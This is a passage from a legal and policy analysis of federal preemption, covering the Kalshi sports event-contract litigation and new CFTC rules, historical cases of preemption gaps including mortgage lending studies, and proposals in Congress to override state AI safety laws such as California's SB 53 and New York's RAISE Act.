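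- The act expressly overrides state gaming laws for certain products that Congress excluded or exempted from ordinary CFTC regulation.
- Under a "special rule" from 2010, the CFTC may bar event contracts that involve gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or activity that is illegal under state or federal law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

Kalshi combines the first three. It certifies that a contract on the Bears complies with the law, then lists the contract. It says the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction because the contract is a swap and Kalshi is a registered exchange. If each step is correct, a state gambling regulator has no power over the contract, even though neither Congress nor the CFTC approved it.

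### How sports reached the futures markets

Before 2000, an exchange had to show that a new futures contract was not contrary to the public interest. The CFTC asked whether businesses could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing "on more than an occasional basis". A contract on one football game might well have failed that test. Congress dropped the test in 2000, when lawmakers wanted to free financial markets from slow approvals.

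The special rule restored some of the CFTC's power over event contracts. In the 2010 Senate debate, Senator Blanche Lincoln cited contracts on the Super Bowl and the Kentucky Derby as examples of what the agency should be able to stop. The CFTC went further the next year with Rule 40.11, which flatly prohibits contracts that involve, relate to or refer to gaming or the other listed activities, though the agency did not define "gaming".

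This hardly mattered for a decade. The Congressional Research Service reports that exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, mostly unrelated to sports. When one exchange tried to list contracts on professional football in 2020, CFTC staff drafted an order against them, and the exchange withdrew them before the commission voted.

Kalshi changed this by winning a case about elections. The CFTC had barred its contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, reasoning that they involved gaming because buying one amounted to placing a bet. In 2024 a federal judge in Washington disagreed, holding that a contract involves gaming only if the underlying event does, and that an election is not a game. Kalshi itself had argued in the case that the gaming category was meant for contracts on things like the Super Bowl.

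The ruling limited the CFTC's power but did not address the states'. After the 2024 presidential election, the agency's new leaders dropped the appeal and took a friendlier view of the industry. In January 2025 the CFTC reviewed another exchange's sports contracts and asked it to suspend trading during the review. The exchange refused, and the agency never barred the contracts. Kalshi started selling its own sports contracts at about the same time.

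Exchanges listed roughly 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, and sports reportedly grew to more than 85% of Kalshi's trading. In December 2025, customers traded about $6 billion of sports contracts through 1.55 million accounts, according to CFTC figures quoted in an investor newsletter, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). Licensed sportsbooks took an average of about $14 billion in bets a month that year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because traders can resell the same contract several times, but the exchanges had clearly become serious rivals to the sportsbooks within a year.

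### The states respond

Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts in March 2025, and Ohio, Illinois and Maryland soon sent similar orders. Kalshi sued several of the states. In April, federal judges in Nevada and New Jersey blocked those states from acting against Kalshi, but in August a judge in Maryland refused to block that state. In November the Nevada judge, Andrew Gordon, lifted his order against Nevada.

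The appeals courts then split. In April 2026 the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada in August.

On September 25, the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio and Tennessee against Kalshi in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). An Ohio trial judge had refused to protect Kalshi from state enforcement, while a Tennessee trial judge had granted it protection. The appeals court concluded that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps, and that even if they were, the act did not preempt either state's gambling laws, expressly or by implication.

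The second reason makes the ruling harder for Kalshi to get around. The CFTC could address the first by writing a rule defining sports contracts as swaps, but that rule alone would not change the act's effect on state law. The ruling is still preliminary, because the court was deciding whether Kalshi should have protection while the lawsuits continue.

The CFTC has also sued states, starting with Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois in April 2026. Arizona had brought misdemeanor charges against Kalshi the month before. In late October the agency sued Utah, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). Utah bans all gambling, so if the CFTC wins, a form of sports betting will be legal there against the legislature's wishes. California sued Kalshi in early December.

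On November 9, Vladeck counted three petitions asking the Supreme Court to review two of the appeals court rulings. New Jersey filed its petition on September 2. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the Court to take New Jersey's case (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Kalshi's response is due on December 7. As of December 5, 2026, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

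### Are sports contracts swaps?

Kalshi's textual argument is straightforward. The definition requires only a "potential" economic consequence, and a football game can affect hotels, broadcasters and sponsors. Kalshi can also point to the special rule, because Congress would have had little reason to let the CFTC bar contracts involving gaming if such contracts could never be traded on CFTC-regulated exchanges.

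The states reply that this reading is too broad. If a contract on the Bears is a swap, a sportsbook's bet on the Bears looks like one too. But the act forbids ordinary people to trade swaps anywhere except on a registered exchange, so this reading would mean that Congress outlawed Nevada's sportsbooks in 2010 and no one noticed. The special rule also covers contracts other than swaps, so it can have a purpose even if sports contracts are not swaps.

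Judge Gordon distinguished between events and outcomes. On this view, a contract on whether a hurricane strikes depends on whether an event occurs, while a contract on who wins a game depends on the outcome of an event that will happen anyway. The distinction is not very convincing, since a Bears victory also either occurs or does not. The argument about Nevada's sportsbooks is stronger.

The CFTC answered that argument with two rules in October 2026. One took effect on publication and removed licensed sportsbooks' bets from the definition of a swap. The other, still a proposal, would write event contracts into the definition (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Together they would avoid the absurd result, but two bets with identical payoffs would fall under different laws depending on who sold them.

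Courts may give these rules some weight because Congress told the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to define "swap" further. But since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they may doubt that the power to clarify a definition lets an agency remove a large part of the gambling industry from state control.

### Does the act displace gambling law?

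If the contracts are swaps, the next dispute is over the meaning of the CFTC's "exclusive" authority. Kalshi argues that it excludes every other regulator, including state gambling commissions. Kalshi also relies on a clause that preserves state law for transactions outside registered exchanges, which seems to imply that state law does not apply to transactions on them. The CFTC also requires exchanges to give traders impartial access, which is difficult if each state can decide what its residents may trade.

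The states argue that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive control over regulating derivatives but did not repeal other laws that affect derivatives. They have three good pieces of textual evidence. Congress expressly overrode state gaming laws for some products, but not for swaps on registered exchanges. In 2010 it barred states from regulating swaps as insurance but did not mention gambling. And the special rule lets the CFTC bar a contract because it involves activity illegal under state law, which suggests that Congress expected state law to keep some force in this area.

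Kalshi has an answer to the first and third points. Congress may have named gaming laws only for products outside the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction because it thought products inside were already protected. The special rule lets the CFTC, not the states, decide what to do about contracts involving illegal activity.

The history favors the states. When Congress wrote the swap definition in 2010, the federal law that *Murphy* later struck down still barred most states from authorizing sports betting. If Kalshi is right, Congress let federal exchanges offer nationwide what it was forbidding most states to license. That is possible, since statutes often reach further than their drafters foresaw, but one would expect clearer wording. The presumption against preemption also helps the states if the Supreme Court applies it, because gambling has long been a state responsibility.

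Kalshi's position is stronger for contracts on inflation or rainfall. Businesses plausibly use these to manage risk, and a state that treated them as gambling could disrupt a useful national market. A ruling that sports contracts are not swaps would not affect that market. The Sixth Circuit's second reason, that the act does not preempt the two states' gambling laws even for swaps, could have broader effects if a state tried to apply such laws to ordinary financial contracts.

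### What protects the customer

State licensing and CFTC regulation were built for different dangers. State regulators worry mostly about people who cannot stop betting, and also about crime and rigged games, while futures regulators worry mostly about manipulated prices and traders who cannot pay.

| | Typical state betting license | CFTC rules, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum age | 21 in most states | No set minimum; exchanges generally admit customers at 18 |
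| Self-exclusion | Companies must refuse people on the state's list | Not required |
| Deposit limits | Companies must often let customers set their own | Not required |
| Integrity monitoring | Companies report suspicious bets; the state can ban risky types of bet | Exchanges must watch for manipulation and may not list contracts that are easy to manipulate |
| Insider trading | Athletes, coaches and officials may not bet on their own sport | Anti-fraud rules cover trading on misappropriated confidential information |
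| Taxes | A share of betting revenue, from 6.75% in Nevada to 51% in New York | No state betting tax |

The federal rules protect market integrity reasonably well. They could be better than some states' rules on insider trading, because they cover anyone who misuses confidential information, not just people in the sport. Exchanges also hold the full payout in advance, so a winner is unlikely to go unpaid. But federal rules do little for someone with a gambling problem. A person on New Jersey's self-exclusion list can open a Kalshi account and bet on the same games. Kalshi's own tools for limiting deposits and taking breaks are voluntary.

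Taxes give states a financial reason to oppose Kalshi. They are not a safety rule, though some states spend part of the money on treating addiction. The financial motive doesn't weaken the states' legal arguments, but it is a reason not to assume that every state complaint is about public health.

### The CFTC's new rules

The CFTC has been writing rules for event contracts quickly. A rule it finished in November requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities and moves event contracts to the futures reporting system from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The rule should make it easier to catch, for example, a team employee who trades on news of an injury before it is public.

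The most important rule governs which contracts exchanges may list. The CFTC proposed it in June as *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), and on December 4 it approved the final version, which takes effect 60 days after publication. The rule replaces the flat prohibition in Rule 40.11 with a two-step test. The CFTC first asks whether an event in a listed activity, such as gaming, determines a contract's payout, and then whether that particular contract is contrary to the public interest.

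The June proposal defined gaming broadly enough to include sports, reversing the view the agency had endorsed before the Ninth Circuit in April. But the proposal treated contracts on the result of a sports event favorably, partly because their prices might give local hotels and restaurants useful information. That benefit seems small compared with the amount of betting involved.

The proposal was stricter about contracts that one person could easily rig, and disfavored those on injuries, referees' decisions, individual plays or pitches, fights, and games below college level. This is sensible, since in 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Cleveland baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for gamblers who had bet with state-regulated companies. The federal approach could be stricter here than many state licenses.

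Enforcement would be slow, however. Under the proposal, the CFTC would have up to 10 days after a contract's listing to start a review, which could last 90 days. The contract could stay on the market throughout, according to Jones Day's *CFTC Proposes Framework for Review of Prediction Market Event Contracts* (2026). A contract on Sunday's game could open, close and pay out before the agency decided. The review would still be useful against a type of contract that an exchange lists every week.

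On December 3 the CFTC also proposed its first detailed protections for ordinary customers. The 226-page proposal would restrict misleading advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds, and the use of credit cards, according to Gayed. The main measures Gayed lists do not include self-exclusion or deposit limits. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal is published, and the agency may change it afterwards, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026).

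### An unenforced ban and an open gap

Rule 40.11 was in force the whole time sports contracts were spreading. If sports are gaming, as the CFTC proposed in June, these contracts appear to have broken the rule from the day they were listed. As of June, the agency had not started any reviews under its current leadership, according to the Congressional Research Service. A court might have found that the rule's flat ban went beyond what Congress authorized, but nobody tested this because the agency did not try to enforce the ban against sports contracts.

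Federal law on sports contracts was stricter on paper than the law in any state with legal betting, but in practice the result resembled the supervision of national banks before 2008.

The regulatory gap differs by state. New Jersey lost the power to enforce its betting rules against Kalshi in April 2025, and more than 19 months later there is still no binding federal rule on self-exclusion or deposit limits. Tennessee was in the same position for part of 2026, until the Sixth Circuit ruled, while Ohio's law was never displaced.

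Nobody seems to have measured the harm from this gap yet. Studies found that debt problems became more common after states legalized online sportsbooks, and a contract on a game is similar enough to a bet that the same could happen with event contracts. The split among the courts may eventually let researchers compare states that can restrict the exchanges with states that cannot.

Hills's argument about unclear statutes fits this case unusually well. Kalshi can wait where it has won in court, but where it has lost, the exchanges need help from Congress and might accept real customer protections in return. Several bills in Congress would ban some categories of event contract, but none has become law.

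The December 3 proposal may be an early effect of state pressure. It came after the CFTC's side had lost in two appeals courts and while states were complaining that federal law lacked consumer safeguards. The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, instead cited the growing number of ordinary people trading derivatives, and the timing alone cannot show which mattered more. But the CFTC had an interest in showing judges and Congress that it could protect customers, and it would probably have had less reason to hurry if the states had already lost.

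## Whether uniform federal rules sped or stalled safety standards

In New Jersey, sports contracts have gone more than 19 months without a binding rule on problem gambling. When Congress displaced state spam laws in 2004, the federal rule took effect the same day. The table compares these and the other cases as of December 2026, but leaves out the internet tax moratorium, which displaced no safety rule.

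| Case | When state law lost force | First binding federal rule | Regulatory gap | Federal rule against state law | Who enforces the federal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle emissions | 1967 | Issued 1966, for 1968 models | None | Based on California's limits | Federal government |
| Libel on websites | February 1996 | None | Almost 31 years, still open | No federal duty | Nobody |
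| Sex trafficking on websites | 2012, when a judge blocked a state law | April 2018 | Just under 6 years | Mixed | Federal and state prosecutors, victims |
| Children's data | 1998–2000, inconsistent laws only | April 2000 | 18 months at most | Stricter, since few states had a rule | Federal agencies, state attorneys general |
| Spam | January 2004 | January 2004 | None | Weaker than California's, but new to 14 states | Federal agencies, state officials, internet providers |
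| Genetically modified food labels | July 2016 | Labels mandatory from January 2022 | About 5½ years | Weaker | Agriculture Department |
| Sports betting | 1992, when most states lost the power to license it | None | Almost 26 years, until *Murphy* | No federal license; state bans remained | Not applicable |
| Sports contracts in New Jersey | April 2025, by court order | None on self-exclusion or deposit limits | Over 19 months, still open | Weaker on problem gambling | CFTC |
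| Stablecoins | From January 2027, as issuers win approval | January 2027 | None expected | Close to New York's | Federal regulators, certified states |
| Data breach notices | **Attempted only** | No general rule | None; state laws apply | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Automated vehicles | **Attempted only** | Crash reporting, 2021; no driving standard | None; state permits apply | Not applicable | NHTSA |
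| Crypto exchanges | **Attempted only** | No general rule on customers' assets | None; state licenses apply | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Why some gaps were short

Where there was little or no gap between preemption and federal standards, Congress had usually written the main duties into the statute that displaced state law. The spam act specified senders' duties, so it could bind them from its first day. The stablecoin act contains its own reserve requirement, although regulators had to fill in the details. Section 230 and the sports betting act set no standard and required no agency to write one, and each left a gap of decades.

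The federal law on genetically modified food shows how preemption can leave a gap when Congress does not write the standard itself. The law ended Vermont's labeling requirement immediately but left the Agriculture Department to design a federal label, which companies did not have to use until 2022, more than five years later.

Deadlines help mainly when missing one has consequences. Carmakers lost nothing while NHTSA spent more than 12 years on its seatbelt-reminder rule. Stablecoin issuers needed their main rule finished, and it was only three months late.

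State enforcement makes the public less dependent on one agency's budget and priorities, though it does not make a federal rule arrive sooner. For example, New York joined the FTC's children's privacy case against YouTube. By contrast, when the CFTC did not enforce its ban on gaming contracts, no state could enforce it instead.

### Nutrition labels

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required nutrition information on most packaged food. Food companies had wanted uniform national rules on both labels and food safety in return for their support, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Food Labeling* (1992). Congress made the labeling rules uniform but let states keep their food safety requirements.

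The act displaced state labeling rules in stages. State rules on imitation foods lost force when President George H. W. Bush signed the act, and those on net weight and ingredient lists lost force a year later. Nutrition labels and health claims needed new federal rules, so state rules on them stayed in force until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written the new ones, which was scheduled for May 1993.

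Congress also prepared for delays at the FDA. The agency had 12 months to propose rules on nutrition labels and 24 months to finish them. If it missed the second deadline, the proposed rules would automatically become final. A company that disliked the proposal therefore could not block it by delaying the process, and had a reason to help the agency finish a better version. This method depends on a reasonably good proposal, since a weak one would also become binding.

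State leaders had worried about weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that the administration came to support uniformity after legislators wrote tough rules and let states enforce them. A state could sue after notifying the FDA if the agency was not already pursuing the case. A state could also ask to keep a different rule that met a particular need for information, if the rule did not conflict with federal law or unduly burden interstate commerce.

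The FDA published its final rules in January 1993, about two months late. Despite this design, Congress changed its mind and in October 1992 barred the government from applying the act to dietary supplements until the end of 1993.

The case is good evidence that a uniform rule can be both prompt and demanding, but weaker evidence on whether uniformity was worthwhile. The Institute of Medicine asked companies what differing state rules cost them and was uncomfortable with how little documentation they had. It also received almost no information on whether the state rules had improved health.

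### Aviation, drugs and medical devices

Federal regulators have set strict standards for aircraft and drugs for decades, but fear of a patchwork of state laws was not the main reason. Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which flew under separate rules. Flying has since become much safer, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from having a single regulator, because better engines, radar and training also contributed.

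Drug companies have had to show the FDA that their products are safe since 1938 and effective since 1962. Fu and Phillips-Robins find no express preemption language in the agency's laws until 1966, when Congress passed a packaging act. The federal drug standards thus came before Congress expressly displaced any state rules in the FDA's field.

States acted before Congress on medical devices. California began requiring approval of new devices in 1970, and Congress followed in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured users. The federal act created a demanding review for the riskiest new devices and barred states from adding different requirements. But older types of device could stay on the market until the FDA called them in for full review, and more than 30 years later it had not finished calling them in.

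The rules for injury lawsuits now differ between medical devices and brand-name drugs. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed the full federal review. A year later it allowed a claim against the maker of a brand-name drug whose label the FDA had approved, noting that such lawsuits can uncover hazards the agency does not know about.

The FDA had sided with the companies on preemption in 2006, in the introduction to a rule on drug labels. It returned to the question in *Preemption Review* (2011), after the Court had declined to follow its views. Drug companies therefore still face state liability as well as a strong federal standard, and the industry has remained large and inventive. This makes it harder to argue that a national market needs immunity from state lawsuits as well as a uniform rule.

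### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear power shows the opposite risk, that a single regulator could be too strict or too slow. At first the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. Concern about safety grew after a fatal accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966. Congress later gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every commercial reactor and keeps two inspectors at each site.

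Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both this commission and the FDA of slowing innovation more than safety justifies. A company can avoid an overly cautious state regulator by starting in another state, but if the only national regulator is too cautious, the product may never reach the market.

The criticism is plausible, but the slow growth of American nuclear power does not clearly support it. The commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, but for most of that period utilities were not asking it to. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than they expected, building costs had soared, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had turned much of the public against new plants.

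States kept some power over nuclear development despite federal control. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that blocked new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety, but the Court accepted California's argument that its concern was economic. Investors therefore faced a strict national regulator and could still be kept from building in some states.

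These cases also show that a stronger standard is not always a success, because a rule that prevents some harms can also keep off the market a product that would have prevented more.

### A natural experiment in banking

Mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis allows an approximate comparison between people who lost state protection and similar people who kept it. Starting in 1999, states passed laws against predatory lending that restricted practices such as charging borrowers for early repayment or lending without checking that they could repay. The equivalent federal law covered only the most expensive loans, about 1% of subprime mortgages (loans made mainly to people with weak credit).

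In January 2004 the OCC exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from most of these state laws, in a rule titled *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals*. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey them. The rule also banned unfair and deceptive practices, and lending based mainly on the home's value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. But the federal rules were less strict than the stronger state laws. Regulators dealt with borrowers' ability to repay through non-binding guidelines as well as bank examinations, orders and sanctions.

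Hawke (2004), the head of the OCC, told the Senate that the agency's preemption rule did not depart dramatically from precedent and that national banks were closely supervised. The rule left some confusion about which state laws still applied, and two years later Congress's auditors recommended in *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006) that the OCC clarify this for state consumer protection laws.

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006, which lenders had sold on to investors. They counted a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. Their method had three steps:

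1. Compare the odds of default on national banks' loans in states with strong lending laws with the odds on national banks' loans in other states. The comparison controlled for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other differences.
2. Calculate how much that ratio changed after the exemption.
3. Divide the result by the equivalent change for independent mortgage companies in the states with strong laws, to remove market trends that affected both kinds of lender.

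For fixed-rate refinance loans, the national banks' ratio rose 32%, from 0.65 before the exemption to about 0.86 after it. The independent companies' ratio rose by roughly 10%. The exemption was therefore associated with 20% higher odds of default (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.20).

The result did not hold for every kind of loan. The odds rose by only about 1% for adjustable-rate refinancing in 2004 and not at all in the next two years. They did not rise for home-purchase loans either. Many of the state laws were weaker for home purchases, which could explain that result but not the difference between the two kinds of refinancing.

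*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012), the published version of the study, again found a larger increase in default risk among exempted loans. But the result was most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the earlier version had found almost no effect. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than any single estimate of its size.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, examined the terms of the loans. Their data covered nearly 7 million mortgages, about half of them in states with strong lending laws. Within those states, they compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, before and after the exemption. This removes the effects of local changes in house prices or demand for credit. They repeated the test using states without such laws as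 an additional comparison.

The exemption made national banks about 14% more likely than other lenders to include a penalty for early repayment. The researchers appear to mean 14 percentage points, since they compare the figure with an average of about 30% of loans. National banks also began lending to riskier borrowers, whose credit scores were about 40 points lower. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), confirmed the increase in penalties by comparing national banks in states with and without the laws.

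Lenders that still had to obey state law changed their behavior too. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors offered more loans with risky features that state law did not restrict, such as letting borrowers put off repaying what they owed. Ding and colleagues used independent mortgage companies to estimate what would have happened without the exemption. If the exemption made those companies' loans riskier as well, the study underestimated its effect on defaults.

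The harm from exempting national banks from state lending laws took a few years to appear, so someone judging the policy in 2006 would probably have called it a success. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, compared counties where national banks were strong with counties where they were weak, within states that had such laws. The exemption raised annual lending by at least 11% in the first group relative to the second. It reduced late payments by about 30% during the boom, probably because struggling borrowers could take out new loans, and increased them by a similar amount in the recession.

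Together, these studies are good evidence that preemption made lending riskier. Unlike in most of the other cases, the state laws had been working. Di Maggio and Kermani cite research that associated them with a 43% reduction in early repayment penalties. The less strict federal rules that immediately replaced them did not provide the same protection.

But preemption was not the main cause of the crisis. Di Maggio and colleagues thought its direct effect explained only about 10% of the increase in features such as early repayment penalties. National banks' loans also defaulted less often than those of independent mortgage companies throughout the period, even though the independents had to follow state law. Hawke was therefore partly right about federal supervision, but that supervision did not make up for the lost state rules.

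### How much the comparison can prove

The table has nine cases in which state law lost force, or soon will, and three attempts. With so few cases, classifying one differently can change the result. The trafficking gap, for example, is just under six years or 22 years, depending on the starting date. The sports betting gap is unusual because strict state bans remained.

The cases are not a random sample either, because people write about preemption when it causes a fight or something goes wrong. Few scholars would have had reason to study a federal rule that replaced similar state rules to everyone's satisfaction. The history may therefore make preemption look more harmful than it usually is. But a state law that Congress displaced before anyone could see its benefits would also attract little attention.

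The harms are too different to add together. A libel victim may lose a career, while the recipient of an unwanted email loses a few seconds. Two years of riskier mortgages probably did more financial damage than two decades of spam. A longer gap is worse than a shorter one for the same risk, but gap length is a poor way to compare total harm across different risks.

The finding that gaps are short when Congress writes the standard into the same statute is partly true by definition. Congress can usually do this only when it has already agreed on what the rule should be, and that agreement may explain both the preemption and the prompt standard. A future Congress that insisted on having a federal standard ready before preempting state rules might therefore pass no law at all, and the states would keep their power. The automatic deadline for nutrition labels is a more useful model because it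 dealt with delay after Congress had agreed on the goal but before anyone had worked out the details.

Nobody knows what Congress would have done without preemption. Without Section 230, it might have required websites to act on complaints, or it might have done nothing while small sites closed to avoid lawsuits. The banking studies measure what borrowers lost when state law stopped applying to some lenders, but not whether preemption made Congress slower to write a national rule.

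### Gridlock as another explanation

Perhaps federal standards come late mainly because Congress struggles to pass laws, whether or not it has preempted state law. The best evidence is the three cases of attempted preemption. California's breach notification law is 23 years old, Nevada's automated vehicle law is 15, and New York's crypto license is 11. Congress left all three in force and the main federal standards are still missing, so preemption cannot have caused these delays.

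Gridlock explains some of the other gaps less well. The 2004 bank exemption came from a regulator and needed no vote in Congress. Courts and the CFTC produced the gap for sports contracts. Congress also repeatedly extended the internet tax moratorium during the decades when it barely changed the law on website liability, so it could pass internet legislation when enough members wanted it.

Preemption determines what protection people have while Congress is deadlocked. A New York rule protects the assets of residents who keep crypto on a licensed exchange while Congress debates a national rule. But people libeled in a post have no claim against a site that knowingly leaves it up, because federal law blocks state claims and provides none of its own.

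It is harder to tell whether preemption makes the deadlock worse, as Hills's theory suggests. Section 230 fits the theory, but breach notification fits it poorly. Companies there faced dozens of state laws and never got the single standard they wanted. State pressure probably contributed to the federal rules on car emissions and nutrition labels, but there are too few cases to estimate how often such pressure leads to federal rules.

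## What the proposals to preempt state AI laws would remove and put in place

Congress has tried to override state AI safety laws but has not yet done so, as with state laws on breach notification and automated vehicles. Since mid-2025, the proposals have gone from a ten-year ban on state regulation with no federal standard to a federal standard that would leave stricter state laws in force. The bills in between would create real federal duties, but some of those duties would start a year or more after states lost the power to regulate.

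### The state laws at stake

The two main state laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both cover companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and protects them from theft. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report that includes the results of those tests. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion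 in damage, in a single incident.

The two laws are very similar, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares them with a federal draft. The two differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and what state officials can do.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
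| Filings on who owns the company | Not required | Required, and kept current |
| Detailed rules | The state reviews key definitions each year | The state's financial regulator can write rules |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California and New York laws are fairly modest. Neither lets the state block a release or requires an outside audit, and a company can satisfy California's without revealing much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, cites Elon Musk's xAI, whose framework complies even though it describes the company's practices only in general terms. New York could use its rulemaking power to demand more, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department could.

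In 2026 Illinois lawmakers passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, which adds independent audits. The companies would choose and pay their own auditors, and the law does not explicitly let any agency write rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding.

Colorado's and Connecticut's laws deal with more everyday harms. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state has since replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. In 2026 Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5, a broad AI law that a technology trade group had asked him to veto. It requires employers who announce mass layoffs to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. Whether a federal bill would preempt laws like these depends on how broadly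 it defines its subject.

### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 had the widest scope of any proposal. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but it exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. The Senate's version worked indirectly, by making the pause a condition of new federal broadband money. Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five before the Senate removed it from the budget bill.

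The bill created no federal duties, so nothing would have replaced the state AI safety rules it covered until the moratorium ended or Congress passed another law.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law at the time. Both have since become models for Congress, and Bullock finds that some transparency provisions in the June 2026 federal draft copy California's almost word for word. A moratorium in 2025 would probably have left Congress without those models, much as a ban on state crypto rules would have left it without New York's stablecoin guidance.

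### The executive order

President Trump tried another route on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says the order did two main things. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the federal broadband program money left over after they have paid for building networks.

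The order does not displace any state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. A conflict is hard to show because Congress has passed no general AI statute, and under the Supreme Court's *Hencely* decision of April 2026, a president's preference for uniform rules cannot substitute for one. The task force's better arguments are probably constitutional, such as that a state law burdens interstate commerce or compels companies to speak.

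The funding condition leaves the state law in force but makes the state give up federal money to keep it. A state expecting $200 million in leftover broadband money, for instance, has to decide whether its AI law is worth that much. Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but it is more doubtful that the executive branch can add an AI condition to a broadband program Congress has already funded.

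The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A binding standard would count as a replacement for those laws, but the commission would need a statute that gives it power over AI developers.

Finally, the order asked for proposed legislation and said it should not preempt state laws on child safety or on the government's own use of AI. In March 2026 the White House published a framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". The House bill introduced in July 2026 contains exceptions similar to the order's.

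### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It was the first prominent proposal to pair preemption with substantial federal safety duties. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to Bullock, Trahan joined because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

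For three years, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have spared generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The preemption clause would then have expired but the federal duties would not, so the federal rules would in effect have become a minimum that states could exceed.

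The draft defined "development" to include training a model, fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. No earlier preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had little to guide them. Bullock thinks the phrase is broader than the spam act's wording, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so judges might have looked at a law's effect as well as its text. The Supreme Court considered effect when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in practice regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

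On that reading, a state law framed as regulating deployed chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks that Idaho's chatbot law for children could have been at risk and that Colorado's SB 189 would almost certainly have been preempted. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

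The federal duties closely resembled the state ones. Like California's law, the draft would have required large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It went further on audits, giving large developers a year from enactment to hire a federally licensed organization that would assess their safety practices every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now writes voluntary guidance, would have become a regulator with $100 million a year and overseen these organizations. Federal and state attorneys general could have sought penalties of up to $1 million a day.

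For frontier safety, the draft would have replaced state laws with a federal standard that was in some ways stronger. Bullock notes, however, that the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The draft would also have preempted state laws on other subjects, such as training data, without creating any equivalent federal duty, so for those laws it was a three-year moratorium.

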